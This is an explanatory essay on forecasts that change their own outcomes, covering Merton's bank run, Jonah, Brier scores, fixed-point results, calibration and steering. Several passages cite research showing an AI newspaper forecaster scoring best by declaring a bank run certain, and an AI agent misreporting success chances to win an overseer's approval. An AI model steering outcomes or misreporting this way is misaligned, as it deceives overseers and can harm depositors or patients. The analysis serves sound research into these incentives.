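# Can a forecaster's track record be trusted when its forecasts move outcomes?

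## What is a forecast that moves its own outcome, and how is accuracy normally scored?

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative, because people read them and act on them. A central bank's projection of its own interest rate, a warning about a bank, a credit rating, an election forecast and a market price can all alter what they describe. People usually decide which forecasters to believe by looking at how often they have been right, but when forecasts affect outcomes, that record can make a forecaster look better or worse than they deserve.

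The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, invented a bank to illustrate a forecast that makes itself true. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 and holds much of its money in assets it can quickly turn into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails. Merton stipulates that it would otherwise have survived for many years. Yet whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure "as proof that he was right from the very beginning".

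The second, much older case is in Biblia's *Jonah 3:1–4:11*, where the prophet Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh has forty days left. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares the city. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Levmore (2026) treats this as the original self-negating prophecy, one that failed because its audience took it seriously. Jonah was angry, and the Bible commentator Henry, in *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, attributed this partly to Jonah's worry that people would take him for a false prophet if Nineveh was still standing on the forty-first day.

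The rumour was a self-fulfilling forecast, which helps to bring about what it predicts, and Jonah's was a self-defeating forecast, which helps to prevent what it predicts. Merton defined self-fulfilling forecasts more narrowly, requiring the belief to be false at the outset. That condition fits his bank example better than it fits some other cases. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable or violent beforehand. Biggs instead asks what would have happened under a different belief, such as whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had held back. This test also works for forecasts stated as probabilities, since a forecast of 60% is neither true nor false on the day it comes out.

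### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%. The first happens and the other two do not. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, then square the gap between each forecast and its outcome:

- 90%, happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70%, did not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- 20%, did not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average, 0.18, is the forecaster's Brier score. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

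The score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that older schemes led forecasters to spend their effort "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He tried his score on ten forecasts of rain, adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome separately for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are double the modern ones. On the modern scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The difference measures how well the real forecaster told wet periods from dry ones. According to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), this was by then among the most widely used scores for rain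 probabilities, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version.

Brier also looked at what forecasters now call calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, 70% of them happen, and the same holds for every other stated probability. The 85 rain forecasts he examined were not calibrated. It rained half the time when the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster gave it less than 20%. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster had some skill, but the forecasts of 80% or more were much too high.

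Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier wrote that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 100%. His score is low only if forecasts are both close to those extremes and well matched to the outcomes.

What made it attractive, though, is that a forecaster gains nothing by shading the truth. Let q be the event's real probability and p the probability the forecaster states. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the penalty is p². The expected score is therefore

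q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecast cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who knows that the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Brier commented that forecasters who exaggerate fool only themselves.

Not every scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster's expected penalty for a forecast of p would be 0.7 − 0.4p. That is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best to report a 70% chance as a certainty. A proper scoring rule is one on which a forecaster expects to do best by stating its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability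 the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers train large language models on a version of the logarithmic score.

### What McCarthy assumed

The calculation above held q fixed while p varied. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated that condition in a 1956 paper on the value of information. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the paper's problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he tells you the probabilities he actually believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes one of McCarthy's assumptions, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the client who pays for the forecast. Boeken and colleagues note that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without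 saying so.

Assuming that a forecast doesn't affect its outcome is harmless in weather forecasting. Merton similarly observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, while predicting a bank's failure can cause it. It is a little odd, then, that a scoring tool built for weather forecasts became a common way to grade forecasts about economies and elections. McCarthy's letter also discusses experts who do control the result. He conjectured that if a business depends entirely on one contractor's actions, the only way to motivate that contractor fully is to sell him the business. That part of the letter is about effort rather than forecasts and involves no scoring rule.

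### The response function

Dropping McCarthy's assumption means replacing the fixed q with a probability that depends on the forecast. The response function f(p) is the event's actual probability once the forecast p is published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use such a function for what a well-informed expert believes after making the prediction. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

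A graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability of the event on the vertical axis. For tomorrow's rain, the line is flat because the chance of rain is the same whether the forecaster says 10% or 90%.

Forecasting a bank run can make one more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. In their example, the real chance of a run is about 8% if the newspaper puts it at zero and about 95% if the newspaper declares a run certain, though the bank's finances are the same in both cases. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a simpler model, using inflation as the example. People who expect prices to rise buy early, and their buying pushes prices up. In the model, the event's probability moves some fraction of the way from its underlying value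 towards the forecast. If the fraction is one half, a forecast of 80% raises an underlying chance of 20% to 50%. If the fraction is zero, the forecast has no effect.

For an epidemic warning, the line slopes down, meaning that the event becomes less likely as the forecast becomes more alarming. In a deliberately crude example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A surge then happens whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, and never when it is higher. A realistic curve would slope down more gently.

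Some curves do both. Chan also models an election in which the favourite's supporters stay at home if the result looks settled. If the favourite's underlying chance is 80%, a forecast of 50% leaves it unchanged, while a forecast of 95% cuts it to about 56%.

Everyday forecasts can also move their own outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine-learning work on the subject, describes a bank whose model rates some customers as likely to default. The bank charges them higher interest, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them, which makes them more likely to graduate, as the schools intend. When drivers leaving a concert all follow the navigation system to the road it predicts will be fastest, they jam that road.

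How strongly a forecast moves its outcome depends on who makes it. Levmore observes that markets rarely respond to one investment manager, but that many people react to well-known predictors who have performed well before, especially those who put their own money behind their forecasts. So a good record tends to strengthen the response to the next forecast, and the longer a forecaster has been right, the less safe it is to read the record as if the forecasts had no effect on outcomes.

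### Four ways to read a record

Suppose a forecaster names ten banks, one at a time, and gives each a 90% chance of failing within the year. Nine fail, so the forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the calibration is exact. A second forecaster makes ten similar forecasts, but only one bank fails. That record scores 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The table gives four possible explanations that fit these two records. The probabilities are invented, but each row is arithmetically consistent.

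| Reading | Chance of failure had the forecast stayed private | Chance of failure once published | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Lucky | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Influential | 20% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Wrong because people heeded the warning | 90% | 10% | 0.73 |

More data separates skill from luck. If each bank really had a 50% chance of failing, nine or more out of ten would fail about once in a hundred tries, so roughly eleven of a thousand forecasters with no special knowledge would have a record this good. Their next ten forecasts would score 0.41 on average, and their apparent skill would soon disappear. Levmore also warns of a dishonest variant, in which a forecaster tells different audiences different things and later shows off only the predictions that came true.

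More data does not help distinguish the skilled forecaster from the influential one, because both keep scoring about 0.09. They differ only in the second column, which nobody observes once the forecast is out. Biggs thinks people understandably confuse the two cases because real foresight is common. Banks do fail because they are insolvent, and students do perform well because they have talent, so people naturally assume that the belief followed the facts. Researchers studying a past bank run can check this only indirectly, for example by asking whether the bank's failure could have been predicted from its earlier accounts.

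The score in the fourth row has another possible explanation. A forecaster who was simply mistaken, about banks whose chance of failing was 10% all along, would also score 0.73. Jonah and any crank can both claim, "It would have happened if I hadn't warned you." Whether the claim is true again depends on the column nobody sees, which is what would have happened without the warning.

Reputations depend on whether forecasts visibly come true, so Levmore expects self-fulfilling forecasts to earn a predictor undeserved credit and self-negating ones to cast doubt on their skill. For example, if a teacher warns a student that they are likely to fail an important test, the student may study harder and pass. The teacher may be thanked, but may also lose credibility with the next student. A predictor who foresees this has a reason to say something other than what they know to be a good prediction.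 In his view, a forecast tests skill only if people ignore it, if they don't know about it, or if it concerns a natural event that would have happened anyway, and even then only over repeated trials. The cleanest test would keep all forecasts secret. Jonah's forecast would probably have come true under that arrangement, since Nineveh would have had no reason to repent.

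## Can a public forecast be right when people react to it?

A public forecast is right only if it comes true after people have reacted to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasts generally could not do this. He argued in a 1928 book that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess the other's next move, knowing that the other is doing the same. Morgenstern saw no end to this chain of guesses, and he thought that adding more people made it worse.

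He also complained that the economy is too complex to show the regular patterns that Harvard's forecasters were charting. If so, nobody can predict it well, even if they keep the forecast private. The Holmes argument is more surprising because it applies even to a forecaster who understands the economy perfectly. Three economists answered it in 1954.

### Allowing for the reaction

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions from public ones, which can affect events. They studied the price of a commodity, which depends on how much suppliers produce, which in turn depends on the price they expect. Herbert Simon made a similar argument that year about elections, where voters may drift towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Can a forecaster who knows how people will react publish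 a number that is wrong at the time but that their reaction will make right?

The 1954 papers proved that some forecast will stay correct after people react to it if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. The proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem when a forecaster publishes several numbers at once. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that the intermediate value theorem from calculus is enough for a single probability.

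Suppose the event's real chance is f(p) when the published forecast is p, where f is a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1]. Then g(p) = f(p) − p is the amount by which the real chance exceeds the forecast.

- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is zero or more because no probability is negative.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is zero or less because no probability exceeds 1.

Since g is continuous, it cannot get from one side of zero to the other without equalling zero somewhere. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is correct after publication. On a graph, f is an unbroken curve that starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

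Suppose a town's water company forecasts summer shortages. Without any warning, the chance of a shortage is 80%, but residents save water in response to the forecast, which lowers that chance by 0.6 points for each percentage point forecast. If the company publishes a forecast of p, the real chance is therefore f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing its private estimate of 80% lowers the real chance to 32%, while publishing 50% lowers it to 50%, which matches the forecast. Over many summers, publishing 80% would average a Brier score of 0.45 and publishing 50% would average 0.25, where lower is better.

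The company can pick 50% only if it knows the curve. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this a stringent requirement, because the forecaster has to know both how far people will believe the forecast and what they will do about it. The correct forecast changes with the degree of belief. If the residents respond half as strongly, so that each point in the forecast lowers the chance of a shortage by only 0.3 points, the correct forecast is about 62%, and publishing 50% leaves a 65% chance of a shortage. So the forecaster may never find the correct forecast, even if one exists.

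Trial and error can sometimes find a forecast that stays right after people react to it. The company could publish 80% for many summers, observe shortages in 32% of them, publish 32%, observe shortages in 61%, and so on. Its forecasts would go 80, 32, 61, 44, 54 and settle on 50, because each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one. Engineers do much the same when they retrain a model on data that its earlier version influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges if the population's response is mild enough, where the limit depends on the shape of the score. For a single probability and the Brier score, the frequency of the event must change by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. If the frequency instead falls by more than one point for each point the forecast rises, corrections near the right forecast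 overshoot by more each time. A town would need centuries to do this because it has only one summer a year, but a lender with thousands of new loans a month might not need long.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction, meaning that anyone who can solve the private problem can solve the public one. This seems right for a forecaster who already knows f, but finding f is a substantial problem of its own. Later theorists also found that the result depends on the simplicity of the 1954 models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) points out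 that the early proofs assume a fixed, deterministic reaction. Its own model has a decision-maker who responds strategically and whose response the forecaster cannot predict with certainty.

### When the response jumps

Grunberg (1986) argues in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases of self-defeating prediction, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. An epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues is an exception. In it, any forecast above 50% triggers distancing that always prevents the epidemic. If f(p) is the probability of an epidemic after a forecast of p, then f(p) = 1 when p is 0.5 or less, and f(p) = 0 when p is higher. A forecast is correct only if f(p) = p, and no forecast meets this condition because f(p) jumps from 1 to 0 without crossing the line f(p) = p.

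A forecaster in this position gets the worst possible score, 1, by saying either 100%, because no surge follows, or 0%, because a surge always does. The best they can do is stay close to 50% and score about 0.25, which a forecaster who knew nothing about epidemics could also get. Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by making separate forecasts of the surge with and without distancing.

The size of the jump matters more than whether there is one. If the curve jumps over the diagonal, some forecast misses by no more than the height of the jump. Votes come in whole numbers, so Simon's curve for a candidate's vote share has jumps too. But if voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, the best forecast is off by at most one vote. The epidemic curve jumps between 0 and 1, the largest jump a probability can make.

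*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, citing Henshel's 1995 work, think reactions in social life are so rarely continuous that the 1954 theorem seldom applies. Organisations do use cut-offs, as when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. But a crowd of people with different thresholds responds fairly smoothly overall. I expect smooth responses from thousands of depositors who each have their own breaking point, and jumps where a single authority follows a published trigger.

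### Calibration without continuity

A forecaster who randomises doesn't need the continuity assumption. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could toss a fair coin before each wave and publish either 50% or 50.1%. A surge follows every forecast of 50% and never follows one of 50.1%. Over many waves, surges happen about half the time, so the record looks calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percentage point. Morgenstern later used randomisation too. In his 1944 book on game theory with John von Neumann, Holmes and Moriarty each do best by choosing at random where to get off the train.

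*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved a general version. Each case has known features x, such as a student's grades. The forecaster draws a forecast p from a distribution that depends on x, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, including with jumps.

The guarantee covers a list of tests chosen beforehand. Each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, depending on the case's features x and the published forecast p. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x,p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which Perdomo identifies as the aim of the 1954 papers. A test that gives girls a weight of 1 and boys 0 checks the same thing for girls. A test that gives weight only to forecasts near 70% checks that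 those events happen about 70% of the time. Researchers call a forecaster who passes a collection of such tests multicalibrated.

One suitable procedure, by Vovk and colleagues, dates from 2005. For each new case:

1. For every forecast p that is available, add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to past cases with similar features and similar forecasts. Call the total S(p).
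2. If S(1) is zero or more, past forecasts near 100% were on balance not too high, so publish 100%. If S(0) is zero or less, publish 0%.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a p where S(p) = 0 and publish that.

Step 3 applies the argument of the 1954 proof to a different curve, S. This curve is continuous even if people's reactions are not smooth, because the forecaster chose a smooth measure of similarity. The forecaster picks a point where past errors balance, so the new error can't systematically add to the old ones, whatever happens. As a result, the accumulated error grows like the square root of the number of cases, and the average error shrinks.

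After n cases the forecaster has used n forecasting rules. For each new case it picks one of them at random and publishes what that rule gives. With a list of k tests, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the error on every test is no more than

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

For ten tests and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. No method can beat that rate in general, because the error shrinks no faster even when estimating how often an ordinary biased coin lands heads.

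If calibration is what we want, then Morgenstern was wrong in a stronger sense than the 1954 papers showed. However, Perdomo's theorem replaces the requirement that people's reactions be continuous in the published number with a requirement that every test on the list be continuous in it. A test that could tell 50% from 50.1% would expose the epidemic forecaster, because surges always follow one number and never the other. The final randomised forecaster also needs new cases to resemble the old ones, with people still reacting in the same way to the same number. That is plausible for a school district's thousands of students, but much less so for presidential elections, because there have been so few of them.

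### Calibrated but useless

Even perfect calibration may be worth very little. Suppose workers will join a strike only if they expect others to, and a forecast of exactly 50% gives the strike a 50% chance of happening, while any higher forecast makes it certain and any lower one makes it impossible.

| Published forecast | Real chance once published | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
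| 0% | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| 30% | 0% | No | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 70% | 100% | No | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 |

In this case, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gets the worst score of any fixed forecast. Always saying 70% would be badly calibrated but score much better. The forecaster can't tell this from their own record, because the outcomes in it are coin flips, for which 50% is the best possible forecast.

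"Performative Prediction", a 2020 paper by Perdomo and three colleagues, introduced two useful terms. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its publication. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have scored better had that other forecast been published instead. In the strike example, 50% is stable but not optimal, while 0% and 100% are both stable and optimal.

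An optimal forecast may not be stable, meaning that a different forecast could score better on the outcomes it produces. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an example in which the event's real chance is one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones, so no single number is correct. A random mixture of 50% and a number slightly above it passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but scores about 0.25, where lower is better. The optimal forecasts are always 0% or always 100%, and each scores 0.01. But after a forecast of 0% the event happens one time in a hundred, so a forecast of 1% would have scored slightly better on those same outcomes. A forecaster who cares only about the score may therefore have a reason to publish an incorrect forecast.

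Checking stability is fairly easy, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because a forecaster can collect the outcomes and see whether another forecast fits them better. Checking optimality is harder because it requires knowing what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no events and the Brier score, forecasters who pass suitable calibration tests are also stable. There is no such result for optimality, so a forecaster can have a long calibrated record even if its forecasts score worse than any others it could have published.

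### Several correct forecasts

The strike has three correct forecasts, including 0% and 100%, and accuracy gives the forecaster no basis for choosing between those two. The water company has only one correct forecast, because a continuous curve that slopes down crosses the diagonal only once. A continuous curve can cross it several times only if it rises somewhere, as it does when people copy each other.

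Palacio-Vera similarly divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, when a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. When everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast without having had a correct private one. Such a forecaster needs only credibility, which a good track record supplies.

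Economists who built on the 1954 work ran into the problem of multiple solutions. In 1961 John Muth proposed the rational expectations hypothesis, that people's forecasts in a market do not differ systematically from the predictions of economic theory. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) describes how economists in the 1970s applied the hypothesis to models that evolve over time and found that more than one set of expectations satisfied it. In the "sunspot" models of the 1980s, a signal with no other bearing on the economy can move it because people expect it to.

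Two public forecasts can have the same expected Brier score even if a bank usually survives after one and usually fails after the other. For example, a run might have a 10% chance of happening if a newspaper forecasts 10%, and a 90% chance if it forecasts 90%. Both forecasts would be calibrated. A correct forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), so both would have an expected score of 0.09.

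The more accurate forecast can lead to the worse outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, discuss hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose that for some patients, a forecast of 95% leads doctors to withdraw treatment, after which 95% die, while a forecast of 40% leads them to continue, after which 40% die. Both forecasts are correct, but the first has a Brier score of 0.05 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy would therefore choose the one that leads to more deaths. Perdomo notes that a developer can use a score that rewards particular outcomes, for example by counting every death against the model whatever it predicted. Such a score would favour the 40% forecast, but it would not measure accuracy.

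## Why can a good score reward influence instead of foresight?

When an event's probability is fixed at q, a forecaster controls only the first term of the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and can lower it only by predicting better. When the forecast moves the event, f(p) takes the place of q, and the forecaster controls both terms of the expected score, which becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

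The first term is error, the squared gap between the forecast and the chance the event ends up having. The second is the event's uncertainty, which is 0.25 when the event's chance is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and zero when the event is certain to happen or not to happen. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) generalizes this split to any proper score, which is the uncertainty in the outcome plus the forecast's distance from the ideal forecast.

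If the chance of rain is 30%, no forecast can have an expected Brier score below 0.21, where lower is better. But a forecaster who can influence an event can get a lower score by making it almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Improving a score this way, by changing the outcome instead of predicting it better, is called steering.

### A newspaper that predicts a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for their newspaper whose AI system predicts a bank run. If the newspaper puts the chance of a run at p, the real chance becomes

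f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts are fixed points, and the newspaper can honestly publish any of them. The table splits the expected score into its two terms for these and three other forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run once published | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
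| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The newspaper gets the best score by announcing that the run is certain, which largely causes it, even though it knows the chance is 94.6%. Compared with an honest forecast of 90%, the exaggeration adds 0.003 in error but removes 0.039 in uncertainty. If the newspaper had published 3% instead, the bank would probably have survived, but the newspaper's score would have been worse.

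The honest forecast also scores worse when a run is unlikely, where 3% beats 10%. Even a small lie improves the score. If the newspaper says 9% instead of 10%, the chance of a run falls to about 9.6%. This adds 0.00004 in error but reduces uncertainty by 0.003, roughly eighty times as much. Because error is squared, a lie one tenth the size adds a hundredth as much error, while the reduction in uncertainty shrinks only to about a tenth.

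The logarithmic score can also reward influence. It imposes an infinite penalty on a wrong forecast of 100%, so it rules out the last row of the table. But the newspaper's best forecast under this score is about 97%, after which a run has a 94% chance.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays from the truth

Calculus gives the size of the distortion. Where the expected Brier score is lowest, its slope is zero (unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%), and this condition simplifies to

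p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the number of points by which the real chance moves when the forecast rises by one point. The left side is the forecaster's misstatement. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or if the forecast is exactly 50%.

The water company was therefore a lucky case, because its honest forecast of 50% was also its best-scoring one. If its customers respond half as strongly, the honest forecast is 61.5%, but a forecast of 59.4% scores best, even though the chance of a shortage is then 62.2%. A forecaster whose warnings work thus has a reason to warn slightly too little, because a weaker warning leaves the shortage more likely and so easier to predict.

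Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such lucky cases are vanishingly rare. For any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably varied family, the probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has the best score is zero. The assumptions rule out forecasts that people ignore, for which f is flat and honesty is best, and the result does not cover honest forecasts of 0% or 100%, like those in the strike example. The theorem therefore applies to forecasters with at least a little influence over an uncertain event. A dishonest forecast can score better even when only one forecast is honest. For any strictly proper rule and any probability between 0% and 100%, the same paper constructs a response function whose only fixed point is that probability and for which some dishonest forecast scores better.

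The equation also limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the real chance. A forecast is never more than 50 points from 50%, so if each point of forecast moves the real chance by at most L points, the error is at most 50L points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 22L points.

In Chan's inflation model, the real chance moves part of the way from its underlying value towards the forecast. If it moves a fifth of the way and the underlying chance is 70%, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which raises the real chance to only 71%. If the underlying chance is 87.5%, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which raises the real chance to 90%. That 10-point error is the largest a best-scoring forecast can have at this level of influence.

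If the chance of an event moves at least halfway toward the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is always 0% or 100%. With an underlying chance of 20% and a halfway move, an honest forecaster says 20% and expects to score 0.16, where lower is better. One who says 0% cuts the chance to 10% and expects to score 0.10. If the event is high inflation, anyone who dislikes inflation would welcome this, so steering is not always harmful.

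Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the same kind of straight-line response. The worst error matched their theoretical limit until the event's chance moved half a point per point of forecast, where the limit is 25 points. With more influence than that, the worst error shrank because the event's chance moved close to the exaggerated forecast. They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and their search for the best-scoring forecast finished in time on 948. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps across the five probabilities, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of those cases. They concluded that errors of more than 5 to 10 points are common in this toy setting.

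These figures show what can happen but are a poor guide to what usually does, because the response functions don't come from real audiences. A forecaster who moves an election by 0.02 points for each point of forecast would gain almost nothing by lying and would be off by at most one point. In the example where the underlying chance is 70% and the forecast pulls it a fifth of the way toward itself, exaggerating improves the expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207. Steering improves the score much more when the response is strong, as it may be in a bank run, or when the event is already close to certain and the forecast can push it the rest of the way.

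### A forecaster who knows less, or wants something else

The argument so far assumes that the forecaster knows f and cares only about the score, but partial knowledge of f is enough to create the incentive. The expected score can also be written as p² + f(p)(1 − 2p), which is linear in f(p) for any given p. A forecaster who is unsure which of several response functions is right can therefore average them and choose the forecast with the best expected score under that average.

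A forecaster who doesn't suspect that its forecasts influence outcomes has no reason to lie, but it can still influence them. Suppose the newspaper corrects its forecast by trial and error over many similar banks, as the water company did over many summers. If it starts at 30%, its forecasts fall to 25%, 20%, 15% and settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, they climb to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest and score equally well, so the newspaper's first guess decides whether most of the banks survive.

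People who choose forecasters by score can also reward influence without meaning to. An editor who hires whichever forecaster has the lowest score will prefer one who gives shaky banks a 100% chance of failing to one who gives them 10%. Similarly, a hospital that picks its model by accuracy may pick the one that leads to more deaths.

The assumption that the forecaster cares only about the score is much more fragile. In the newspaper's case, announcing that a run is certain improves its Brier score by 0.024 compared with saying 3%, but raises the chance of a run by about 86 percentage points. A newspaper that dislikes a run only as much as a 0.03 penalty on its Brier score would do better to say about 3%. Most human forecasters presumably care more than that about a bank failing. But some would profit from a failure, so both the score and the money give them a reason to announce a run.

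Other motives can distort a forecast even when the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent, such as an AI system, that needs an overseer's approval to take an action and reports the chance that the action will succeed. The overseer rewards the agent for accuracy with a proper score, but the agent also values the approval.

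Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the Brier scale. If the overseer approves any report of at least 70%, an agent whose action has a 55% chance will report 70%, because the exaggeration raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.0225. But the overseer can anticipate this and require a report of 90%. Exaggerating from 70% to 90% raises the expected penalty by 0.04, so only agents with at least a 70% chance find it worthwhile to report 90%. The overseer then approves the right actions, even though every agent with a chance between 70% and 90% falsely reports 90%.

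Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever the overseer can sort agents perfectly like this, the approval rule that is best for the overseer also gives agents a reason to misreport. If the true chances between 70% and 90% are evenly spread, the actions reported at exactly 90% succeed about 80% of the time. Someone who checked only that record would think the agents were merely overconfident.

### What forecasts and outcomes alone can tell an observer

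A long record lets an observer estimate f(p) at the forecasts the forecaster used, and so calculate both terms of the score. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the standard way to break down a record into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't) and uncertainty, which indicates how difficult the forecasting problem was in general. But low uncertainty may mean either that the events were easy to predict or that the forecasts influenced them, because the record can't be used to estimate f at any other forecast.

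An influential forecaster can score very well on this breakdown while knowing nothing about individual cases. Suppose many identical banks all respond to the newspaper's formula, and for each bank the newspaper tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 10% or 90%. Runs follow 10% of the low forecasts and 90% of the high ones, so calibration is perfect. Half the banks suffer a run, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, while the newspaper scores 0.09. By the usual measures it is very good at telling weak banks from strong ones, even though the banks are identical. Perdomo remarks that such data might lead us to believe the forecaster has no influence at all and is "just a great predictor".

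An observer can't reliably tell from the record whether a forecaster lies to get a better score. A forecaster who gains from pushing events towards certainty, as the newspaper does, will give forecasts that are too extreme. When the newspaper forecasts a 3% chance of a run, one happens 8% of the time, and when it forecasts 100%, one happens 95% of the time. But ordinary overconfidence produces the same pattern, and Brier's rain forecaster showed it at the high end without any power over the weather. An honest forecaster can also have enormous influence without this pattern appearing in the record.

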